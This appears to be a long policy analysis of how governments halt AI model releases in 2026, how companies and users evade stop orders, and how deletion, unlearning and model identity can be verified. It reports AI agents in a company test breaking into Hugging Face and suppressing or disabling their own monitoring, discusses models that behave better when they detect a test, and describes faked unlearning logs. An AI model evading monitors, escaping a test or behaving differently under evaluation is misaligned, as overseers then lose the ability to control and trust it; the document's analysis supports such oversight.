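The best argument for the order is speed. If a method of defeating a public model's safeguards spreads, thousands of people can use it before a hearing begins, and nobody can undo the attacks afterwards. Sacks described the controls as a last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety. According to Semafor, department spokesman Benno Kass also cited the speed of the government's work when Mythos 5 partly returned, though Fable 5 was still blocked. Anthropic's own if-then policy would not have forced it to act, because the policy contains no duty to withdraw a released model.

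The quick withdrawal also weakened some of the defences that the government wanted to protect, because the partners who lost Mythos 5 had been using it to find weaknesses in their own systems. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic objected mainly to the standard used for the recall. It doubts that any company can currently build a model whose safeguards nobody can bypass. If one narrow bypass is enough for a recall, the company argued, that standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry. This is a fair criticism of a test that requires the risk to be eliminated, but it would not apply to a rule based on how much harm a bypass makes possible. Anthropic now proposes to measure that harm with an industry-wide scoring system.

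Some critics suspected a political motive. In February, Trump had directed agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons (R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*). The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was still fighting the label in court in June. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the libertarian R Street Institute, said that taking down Anthropic had apparently become a priority for the administration (*Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities.

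These facts make the suspicion reasonable but do not prove it. The administration restored both models within three weeks, which it probably would not have done if it had planned to cripple the company. By September 2, Lutnick was saying "We trust Anthropic", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). He said the company had "done what we asked", which could mean that the models had become safer or only that Anthropic had become more cooperative. A published test would have helped the government most if its concern was genuine, because it could then have shown that it would have stopped any company's model on the same evidence.

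### GPT-5.6 and a licensing system in practice

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners at the government's request. It told the government who the partners were. OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government cleared a broad release by July 8.

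The executive order of June 2 describes a voluntary programme and states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for new models. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that the government's steps have together created one anyway, although no single step amounts to a licensing system. Anthropic's experience showed other developers what could happen if they refused a request, and OpenAI then waited for permission. Conner works for a think tank that opposes the administration on many issues, but he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

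"Licensing" describes the effect on OpenAI well, but OpenAI received only a request. A formal licence has published criteria and ends in a decision that the applicant can challenge. A company that complies with a request has no order to challenge in court, and its competitors can't tell what they would have to show to get the same permission.

The administration finished a framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, the legal publication Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions* (Conner (2026)), which analyzes what remains unclear because of this secrecy, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

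A review before release, like a recall, does little about agents that a developer runs in its own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models behind the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21, less than two weeks after the clearance.

### Bills that would put the power into law

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process based on technical facts. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. At the end of June, the company added that such rules should apply equally to all leading developers.

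Two proposals from the autumn would structure the power very differently. On September 23, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch presented the AI Regulator Act, which would create a Federal Digital Commission. According to Quasa's *AI Regulator Act* (2026), the most advanced models would need the commission's certification before release. The commission could also suspend public distribution of a potentially catastrophic model for up to six months, or until adequate safeguards were in place.

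The other is a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress before Politico published it on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates criticised the draft as weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

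| | Export letter of June 12 | AI Regulator Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | New federal commission | A court |
| What the decision requires | "Unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Potential for catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| How long a stop lasts | Until a further letter | Up to six months, or until adequate safeguards exist | Not compared here |
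| If the evidence is unclear | The model stops | The commission can stop the model | The model stays available |

The "or" in the AI Regulator Act needs careful drafting. Suppose the developer still lacks adequate safeguards after six months. If the pause ends at six months or when the safeguards exist, whichever comes first, distribution resumes even though nobody has shown that the risk is under control. If it ends only once the safeguards exist, the bill contains a true cessation clause and the six-month period has little effect. Quasa treats the six months as an upper limit that good safeguards can shorten. On that reading, the certification requirement would have to keep an unsafe model off the market after the pause, and it is not obvious how that would work for a model the commission had already certified.

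The bill would allow penalties of up to 15% of a company's worldwide revenue in the previous year, five times the share that the EU can take under the AI Act. A company with revenue of $20 billion could face a penalty of up to $3 billion.

Anthropic's draft would have made the order of June 12 much harder to obtain. The government would have had to present its evidence to a judge, and a bypass whose results weaker models could match would probably not have been enough. That protects companies against arbitrary or political orders. But a requirement of imminent catastrophe also rules out some stops that would be worth making. Suppose there is a 2% chance that leaving a model online for another month will lead to an attack costing $50 billion. The expected damage is

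0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion.

If a month offline costs the company and its customers $300 million, stopping the model is clearly the better choice. But the government would have to persuade a judge that a 2% chance counts as imminent, and it would very likely fail.

An official allowed to act on a 2% chance could make up that estimate, and it would be hard to disprove. One compromise would let the government stop a model for, say, two weeks, after which the order would lapse unless a court confirmed it on published evidence. Conner similarly recommends a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional veto. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, combines an emergency power with independent audits and incident reports, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

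The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic has said it would rewrite its wording on this point, which it called "not precise enough". The wording matters because a state has since taken one of the largest developers to court.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta's suit calls this a "public nuisance", a state-law term for conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

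OpenAI replied that the case appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the incident. Bonta counts the attack among "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The complaint also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A developer that publishes its failures gives prosecutors material, and other companies may remember this when they decide what to disclose.

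The suit covers conduct that the June letters did not, because it concerns how OpenAI develops and tests its models as well as what it sells. A judge could, for instance, order the company to halt any test that it cannot show is isolated from the internet, which would be a court-enforced cessation clause. Bonta's request for changed practices allows for such an order but does not guarantee one.

A claim for profits is harder to quantify. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, not serving customers, so the state would have to show how much OpenAI earned or saved by testing them without better safeguards. It would also have to persuade a court after a full hearing. OpenAI will be able to contest the evidence, which Anthropic had no chance to do in June, but the state did not sue until almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

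## How companies and users have got around stop orders

Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's June 12, 2026 letter the day it arrived. Other orders are harder to enforce because the company has no office in the regulator's country, users can hide their location, or other people already have copies of the model. The table sorts the main ways around a stop by who uses them and which part of the cessation clause fails.

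| Who gets around the stop | How | Part that fails | Main case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | They hide their location | Scope of the stop | ChatGPT in Italy |
| A provider abroad | It ignores the order or denies that the law applies | Sanction | Clearview AI |
| A manufacturer | It makes the product behave well only during tests | Test of control | Volkswagen |
| Anyone with a copy | They keep running downloaded weights | Scope of the stop | WizardLM 2 |
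| A provider or deployer | It changes the name, the version or the operator | System covered | Nvidia's chips, San Francisco's police |

A company bound only by its own policy hardly needs any of these, since it can loosen its thresholds.

### Italian users who hid their location

OpenAI responded to the Garante's spring 2023 order against ChatGPT by blocking visitors with Italian internet addresses. Users could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which passes their traffic through a server in another country, or with Tor, a free network that relays traffic through several computers. This did not violate the order, which bound only OpenAI.

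The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied the halt in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. In an appendix, they used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it. On the first working day after the block, the share of Google searches about VPNs was 52 points above that estimate, on a scale that Google adjusts for each country. Over the whole working week, it averaged 21 points above the estimate. About 10% more people than expected connected to Tor through "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block. The number using Tor's ordinary entry points hardly changed.

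This is good evidence that many Italians looked for a way around the block, but it doesn't show how many got back into ChatGPT. Tor has many other uses, and the economists had no daily data on VPN use. The rise in searches faded within days, either because people had found a working tool or because they had given up.

The main part of the study concerns programmers' output on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the change in Italy with the change in Austria, France and Spain over the same days, to cancel out anything that affected all four countries, such as the approach of Easter. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the first version of the study, covered about 8,000 users and did not include Spain. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished piece of software fell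 by about half for two working days and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that these users had spent the time looking for ways around the block.

The 2024 version replaced that result. It covered more than 36,000 users over the four working days on either side of the block and found no significant overall change in output. Italian programmers resolved fewer reported problems, while those with newer accounts became slightly more productive, perhaps because they no longer had to fix ChatGPT's mistakes. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the halt, found an immediate 8.7% drop in productivity.

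If some users kept their access, an average like this understates the effect on those who lost it. Suppose 30% of the programmers got around the block and worked as before. The drop among the others would then be

8.7% / 0.7 ≈ 12.4%.

But nobody knows the true percentage or can work it out from the programmers' output. A result of zero could mean that nearly everyone got around the block, that ChatGPT made little difference to programming in 2023, or that people switched to tools such as GitHub Copilot, which stayed available in Italy.

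The only countermeasure was OpenAI's own location check. The halt ended after four weeks, before anyone had to try a stricter check, such as where a user's payment card was issued. The gaps in the block probably mattered little to the Garante, which wanted OpenAI to change its practices and got most of what it asked for. They would matter much more if a regulator wanted to keep a dangerous capability away from attackers, who are more motivated than most users to get around a block.

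### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, copied photos of people from websites and social media into a database and sells face searches to police forces. Five European authorities fined it and ordered it to stop.

| Authority | Fine | Order | Clearview's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | Stop and delete the data | No challenge |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop and delete the data | Appeal |
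| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | Stop and delete the data | No challenge |
| France, 2022 | €20 million, and €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying | Stop and delete the data, with two months to comply | No proof of compliance |
| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | End the violations or pay up to €5.1 million more | No objection |

The EU fines total about €96 million. The privacy group noyb says that Clearview neither challenged the EU decisions nor obeyed them. The group also says that the company has not paid the fines and has no establishment in the EU (The Star, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). An authority can normally seize money or property only in its own country, so EU authorities can take little from Clearview. Clearview told Tech Monitor that EU privacy law did not apply to it and that the Dutch decision was "unenforceable".

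The French order put the burden of proof on Clearview. *Facial recognition*, a notice from the EDPB, the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, reports that the company had two months to show that it had complied and sent nothing. The French authority treated this as a breach and imposed the extra €5.2 million. An "unless" clause should work this way when evidence is missing, but here the penalty only added to the fines Clearview was already ignoring.

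Unpaid fines are common even for companies with large European offices. Ireland's data protection authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). But Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, so the companies may still pay much of the rest. Clearview didn't contest its EU fines, but the authorities still have no obvious way to collect them.

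Regulators have therefore turned to organisations in their own countries that use Clearview or might use it. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that using Clearview would be illegal. Sweden's regulator had already fined the country's police about €250,000 in 2021 for using the service. Clearview can lose European customers this way, but nobody's face is removed from its database.

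The Dutch authority also said it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI* quotes the authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying that directors are liable if they know about a violation and have the power to stop it but don't. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria. If prosecutors accept the case, criminal law could be more effective than a fine against the company, since its managers may want to travel to Europe.

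### The British appeal

In Britain, Clearview has argued that the regulator had no power over it. UK data protection law covers a foreign company if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. In 2023 a tribunal cancelled the fine and the order because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and government bodies. A higher tribunal largely reversed this in October 2025, according to the regulator's statement, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (ICO, 2025). The higher tribunal found that Clearview's work did relate to monitoring, and that serving foreign governments did not exempt it.

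Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which held a three-day hearing in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes three questions before the court:

- Does Clearview itself monitor people's behaviour?
- If only its customers do, does its work "relate to" their monitoring?
- If so, is that work exempt because the customers are foreign states?

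Rijo relies on a document from Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the regulator, and did not have Clearview's written arguments. The group says Clearview loses if the answer to the first question is yes, because Clearview claims no exemption for monitoring it does itself.

Clearview also argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). This may be true, since a photo copied from the internet seldom shows where the person lives. To be sure of removing everyone in the UK, Clearview might have to delete photos of many other people too.

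More than four years after the original order, the courts were still deciding whether the regulator could issue it. If the regulator wins, the case will normally return to the lower tribunal, which has yet to rule on whether the fine and the order were justified. If the tribunal upholds the order, the regulator would face the same problem as its EU counterparts in enforcing it against a company whose servers and money are in the United States. The ruling could still help it against other foreign companies that have something to lose in Britain.

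### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In January 2025, the Garante asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this completely inadequate and on January 30 ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data at once.

South Korea's data protection commission got much more cooperation within a few weeks. DeepSeek appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. On February 15, on the commission's advice, it removed its app from Korean app stores. The commission reported in April that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent. The data included the text of their prompts, which went to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped the transfer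 of prompts and revised its privacy policy. New downloads resumed on April 28, after 72 days.

The Korean stop was also much milder. It blocked only new downloads, so existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open. In the EU AI Act's terms, this was a withdrawal without a recall. DeepSeek gave up relatively little and had a clear way to resume downloads, which may explain why it cooperated. But it may also have valued the Korean market more, or learned from the reaction in Italy. Two cases are too few to tell. They do show that a company can refuse one regulator and negotiate with another almost at the same time, so being based abroad does not by itself put a provider beyond regulators' reach.

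### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Unlike Clearview, which ignored its regulators, Volkswagen gave its regulators false evidence. Its software falsified the test itself, whereas Cruise's incomplete disclosure concealed part of an accident that had already happened. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (Fitsilis, 2019) includes the Volkswagen affair among eight case studies of how authorities regulate algorithms.

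American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed and published pattern of speeds. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software switched the emission controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, including nearly 500,000 in the United States.

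Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference in 2014 by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted far too much. Regulators made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until it explained the results, and in September 2015 the company admitted the deception.

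The threat to withhold approval was a cessation clause in practice, because Volkswagen couldn't sell its new cars until it resolved the doubts about the old ones. The company had made excuses for the road measurements for more than a year, but it confessed once it began losing sales for lack of evidence.

In 2016, Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly on buying back or repairing cars and compensating their owners. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and paid a further $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The EU introduced road tests for new car models that year, and later diesels have generally emitted much less on the road. The road tests worked because they were much harder for software to distinguish from normal driving.

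An AI provider could do something similar if a regulator always sends the same test questions from the same accounts. The provider could recognise those requests and apply stricter safeguards only to them. The European Commission can make this harder by requiring a provider to switch off logging during an evaluation. Testing a system through ordinary customer accounts would be the nearest equivalent to measuring a car on the road.

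The comparison with Volkswagen is weaker in three respects:

- **Intent:** Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch deliberately, whereas a model could learn in training to behave differently when a situation looks like a test, even if nobody intended it.
- **Inspection:** Investigators could find the switch in Volkswagen's software once they knew what to look for. In a model, such behaviour may be spread over billions of weights, and no single instruction need contain it.
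- **Measurement:** A car's exhaust contains a measurable amount of nitrogen oxides on any road. A dangerous answer from a chatbot may appear only after an unusual request, so a thousand ordinary conversations might not reveal it.

A regulator that catches an AI system behaving better in tests would therefore still have to find out whether anyone at the company intended this. Intent matters a great deal for a fine or a prosecution, but it hardly matters for the decision to stop the system, because the test results are unreliable either way.

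### Downloaded weights and revocable licences

DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model under an open licence in January 2025. Neither the Italian nor the Korean measure affected downloaded copies, so an Italian company could still run R1 on its own server. This would not defeat the purpose of a privacy order, because no data would go to DeepSeek in China. But if the order had concerned dangerous abilities of the model itself, anyone with a copy could have got around it.

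Developers can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, because the model can run offline and developers usually don't know who has a copy.

In April 2024, Microsoft published its model WizardLM 2 on Hugging Face and soon deleted it because staff had skipped a test for toxic output, but users had already downloaded the model and were sharing it. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) points out that Microsoft could not withdraw users' permission, because it had released the model under the Apache licence. Common open licences let users keep using and sharing the material, and end that permission, if at all, only when a user breaks the terms.

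Gagnon and colleagues propose licences that the developer can change or revoke. Developers could require all users to stop using a model, move to a newer version or accept new restrictions. They would need a good-faith reason, such as a failed safeguard or a danger to the public, and would have to treat all users alike and give them time to adapt. Anyone who had passed the model on would also have to pass on the developer's notice.

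This would remove the legal obstacle but not the technical one. Gagnon and colleagues find no effective "kill switch" in the systems through which developers share code and models, because copies send no information back to the original. Many users would never hear of a revocation, so the researchers suggest registering them for a newsletter or having the hosting platforms notify them. If 10,000 people downloaded a model and 99% of them deleted it when asked, 100 people would still have copies, and any of them could upload the model again.

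A revocable licence could still be useful against companies. A hospital or a bank would probably obey a notice, since the developer could sue it and its customers might find out. A criminal who uses the model for fraud would have no such reason to comply. Revocable licences will also deter some businesses, which won't want a model they might suddenly have to replace. The Free Software Foundation does not consider software free if its developer can revoke the licence when the user has done nothing wrong.

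Gagnon and colleagues also ask what happens when the FTC orders a company to delete a model it has already released openly. The company can destroy its own copies, but the public copies remain. In 2024, nobody knew how the FTC would treat such a company. If the release had no consequences, a company that expected an order could publish its weights first and then truthfully swear that it had deleted every copy it held. The only dependable countermeasure is to examine the risks before the weights are published.

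### New names, new versions and other operators

If a city inspector orders the fictional shop to stop using "FaceFinder 2", the shop could install FaceFinder 3, or the supplier could sell it the same software as "StoreGuard". A related company could run the cameras and phone the shop's guards whenever it got a match. The order's wording might not cover any of these, although visitors would face the same risk. A new name can also help a company escape a bad reputation, as PredPol may have hoped when it became Geolitica.

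The best-known example of getting around a restriction by releasing a new version involves the chips used to train AI. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 reached exactly that speed. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a nearly identical chip limited to 400 gigabytes per second. This was legal because the rule defined restricted chips by numerical thresholds, and the A800 stayed below one of them.

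A year later, the Commerce Department removed data speed from the definition and relied on computing performance, which brought the A800 under the restrictions. The broader definition didn't stop Nvidia from redesigning its chips, but the H20, which it made to comply with the new limits, had much less computing power.

An order against an AI system can avoid some of this by describing what the system does instead of naming it. The Rite Aid order covers any automated biometric system used on customers for security or surveillance, so it would still apply to a system with a new name or version. Everalbum's order went beyond finished products to cover any model developed "in whole or in part" from the users' biometric data. But a definition can be too broad. If the inspector's order covered "any software that processes images of faces", the shop's staff couldn't use a phone that unlocks by recognising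 its owner's face.

The Rite Aid order deals with a change of operator by binding "successors and assigns" and forbidding the company to help anyone else use facial recognition in its shops during the five-year ban. FTC orders also usually require a company to report mergers, sales and new subsidiaries that could affect compliance. A federal court injunction goes further by also binding outsiders who know about it and actively help the company violate it. Because Rite Aid closed, the wording of its order is largely untested.

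San Francisco defined its facial recognition ban broadly but enforced it weakly. In 2019 the city banned its departments from using the technology or information obtained with it, so asking another agency to run a search also violated the ban. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other agencies to run at least five searches, none of which produced a match. A police spokesperson admitted that the requests violated the ban, but the department had faced no consequences from the city.

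## Experiments on proving that a model was deleted or switched off

The FTC has relied on sworn statements that companies deleted their models, but an oath gives outsiders no way to check whether the signer was right. Researchers have developed tests that could supply some of the missing evidence, though the kind of test depends on what the company has to prove. Suppose the supplier of the fictional shop's cameras trained its face-matching model partly on 10,000 photos it had no right to use. A regulator could require the supplier to show that:

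- the photos no longer influence the model
- no copy of the model's weights remains
- the online service behind the cameras no longer runs the model.

A supplier can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. It may retrain its model without the photos but still have the old weights on a backup drive, or switch the service to another model but keep using the old one inside the company.

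### The definition of machine unlearning

Retraining the model from scratch without the unlawful photos would remove their influence, but this is expensive for a large model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a cheaper method, in which the supplier splits its data into parts beforehand, trains a separate model on each part and combines the models' answers. If there are 20 equal parts and all the unlawful photos are in one of them, the supplier has to repeat only 5% of the training, but if the photos are spread over all 20 parts, it has to repeat all of it.

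Other methods of machine unlearning adjust the existing weights to imitate retraining. Because training depends partly on chance, the same data can produce many slightly different models, so the formal definition compares probabilities. Let U be the model after unlearning and R a model trained only on the remaining data. As Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) explain in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, a method achieves (ε, δ)-certified unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

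Pr[U is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R is in S] + δ,

and the same holds with U and R exchanged. In words, unlearning must not make any outcome much more or less likely than retraining would. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, unlearning is statistically identical to retraining.

Suppose someone receives either U or R, with equal probability, and has to guess which it is. If δ is zero, their probability of being right is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, barely better than chance, but 99.3% for ε = 5.

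### Why the weights don't show which data a company used

During training, a company usually adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on the average effect of a small batch of examples. Thudi and colleagues show that different batches can have almost the same average effect. In a toy model with a single weight, a batch containing a forbidden photo with an effect of 4 and a permitted one with an effect of 2 raises the weight by 3. A batch of two permitted photos with effects of 1 and 5 also raises it by 3. Both batches produce the same final weight, so no one can tell from that weight whether the company used the forbidden photo.

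A dishonest company could fake a training log. To keep such a log, a company saves intermediate versions of the model and records which data it used between them. An auditor then repeats some of the steps to check that they lead from one version to the next. The company could pass this check by replacing the forbidden photos in the log with permitted ones that have nearly the same effect on the model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can only claim to have followed a particular procedure, and that outsiders must be able to audit the procedure itself.

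*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a dishonest form of retraining that passed both main kinds of check that existed at the time, yet preserved information from the data it was supposed to remove. In one kind of check, people plant marked examples in their data before training and later test whether the model still reacts to them. The other kind relies on repeating logged steps.

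*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) is less pessimistic. It finds that an auditor can easily detect current forgeries, because the substitute batches do not reproduce the original steps closely enough. This works better against a company that invents a log for training that never took place than against the dishonest retraining, where the company carries out the steps it records but chooses its batches with an improper aim. The auditor could counter this by setting the random order in which the company uses its data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of unlearning, with defences against two known ways of choosing substitute batches.

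### Recent tests of unlearning

Sarmasarkar and colleagues test the unlearning method itself. They randomly choose half of a pool of data batches, train a model on those batches together with other data, and then apply the method to remove them. An auditor examines the resulting model and guesses which batches were used in training and then removed, and which were never used. If unlearning works, the auditor should do little better than chance. After several rounds, the number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε.

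On image and text data, methods with a mathematical guarantee produced very small bounds on ε, so the audit found nothing to contradict the guarantee. Methods without one, such as training the model further on the remaining data, often produced bounds above 50. At ε = 50, the definition allows one probability to be about 5 × 10²¹ times the other, which is practically no restriction.

A small bound does not prove that ε is small, however, since a better auditor might guess more accurately. The auditor also has to repeat the training and unlearning many times, which would be far too expensive for a large language model. Even a perfect result would be about the method and would not show whether the company had applied it to the model its customers use.

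An outsider would find it much easier to check the model's answers. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that comparison with a retrained model generally can't be audited, and proposes a criterion that can be checked statistically from outputs. But in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026), Zhou, Zhu and Liu built fake unlearning methods that changed a model's answers without removing what it had learned. Output-based tests accepted the fakes about 97% of the time.

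In one version, the researchers altered only the model's last layer, so a company could immediately recover the supposedly removed knowledge by restoring the old layer. An auditor could look for hidden knowledge by briefly training the model on the removed data and measuring how quickly it relearns them. But Zhang and colleagues note that such measures mean little without a properly retrained model for comparison, which the people who asked for the deletion don't have.

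Zhou and colleagues' own check compares the internal activity of the original and unlearned models. It uses both the removed examples and similar ones that the company kept, to distinguish targeted removal from a general change in the model. The check was right in about 95% to 99% of cases and rejected more than 99% of the fakes. So far it has worked on image classifiers, which are far smaller than today's language models.

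Checking the new model requires the original, so an order to delete the original immediately would make the check impossible. The regulator could let a trusted third party hold the original until the check is finished, but another copy would exist in the meantime.

Utsunomiya and colleagues propose making companies' use of data verifiable before and during training, which would avoid much of this difficulty. Their reasons are mainly legal, but the experiments support the same advice. A supplier that records the source of every photo from the start can show much more than one that has to reconstruct the sources after a complaint.

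### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

An auditor can prove that a model still exists by finding a copy, but cannot easily prove that no copy remains, because weights on an unplugged drive send no signal and copying a file leaves the original unchanged. The files are also easy to hide, since a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

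The available evidence can still make a hidden copy less likely. Someone who has to sign a sworn statement has a reason to search properly first. Storage logs can record who read, copied or sent the file. If the supplier's log shows that staff made three copies, the auditor knows to ask about three deletions. The log is more convincing if the system sends each entry to an outside party immediately, so that the company can't rewrite it later. The log does not cover any machine where someone had switched logging off.

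Hardware could help more, but only if the company prepares in advance. The company could encrypt the weights and allow only protected chips to decrypt them. Destroying the key would then make every encrypted copy useless, including copies nobody knew about. This fails if anyone saved an unencrypted version, for instance during training, or kept a second copy of the key.

Suppose inspectors search a random 900 of the company's 1,000 drives. If one of the 1,000 drives holds a hidden copy of the model, they have a 90% chance of finding it. If two drives each hold a copy, the chance of finding at least one rises to 99%, but the chance of finding both is only 81%. Inspection is therefore a better way to catch a dishonest company than to make sure the model is gone. Inspectors would also miss a copy kept elsewhere, such as on a drive at an employee's home.

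Inspectors can also easily miss an altered copy. They can identify an exact duplicate by its hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. But slightly rounding the weights changes the hash and leaves the model working almost as before, so inspectors would have to compare the weights directly.

A company cannot prove that no copy of its old model remains, so a cessation clause that requires this proof before the company restarts its service would keep even an honest company from ever restarting. A workable clause would require steps the company can demonstrate, such as deleting all listed copies, destroying the keys, keeping complete logs and giving inspectors access.

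### Testing which model a service runs

Customers of an online service see only its answers, but different models tend to answer the same questions differently. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. The auditor collects answers to a set of prompts from a trusted copy of the model.
2. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and collects its answers.
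3. A program compares the answers character by character, to see whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source.
4. The program calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.
5. If that probability is below a limit set in advance, such as 5%, the auditor concludes that the service does not run the model in its original form. Otherwise, the auditor has found no evidence of a difference.

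With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% for subtle changes such as quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save money. The test always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but its power was only about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A company may have quantised the model or made a software error, so a difference doesn't show that it cheated. The researchers disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, which passed every test.

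*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler test that works on current models such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The test repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models favour some options even when told to choose at random. For example, an auditor might ask for one of three colours, collecting 1,000 answers from the trusted model and 50 from the service.

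| Colour | Trusted model | Service | Expected from the service if both run the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 600 | 20 | 29.5 |
| Red | 300 | 20 | 15.2 |
| Green | 100 | 10 | 5.2 |

The expected counts come from pooling all 1,050 answers. For each of the six observed counts, the auditor squares its difference from the expected count and divides by the expected count. The six results add up to about 9.3. If both services ran the same model, chance would produce a total above 6.0 only 5% of the time, and one above 9.3 less than 1% of the time. The auditor would therefore reject the claim that the services run the same model.

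The full test uses five such questions with 50 answers each, or 250 requests. It gives most weight to the questions that show the clearest differences. For the four models that Miao and colleagues examined most closely, more than 99.5% of the decisions were correct, and each audit cost less than five cents.

### What the tests found among resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined resellers that sell access to well-known models in countries where the developers don't. They found 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers, and tested 24 model offerings from three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed an identity test that compares a service's answers with those of known models. At two resellers, the supposed GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

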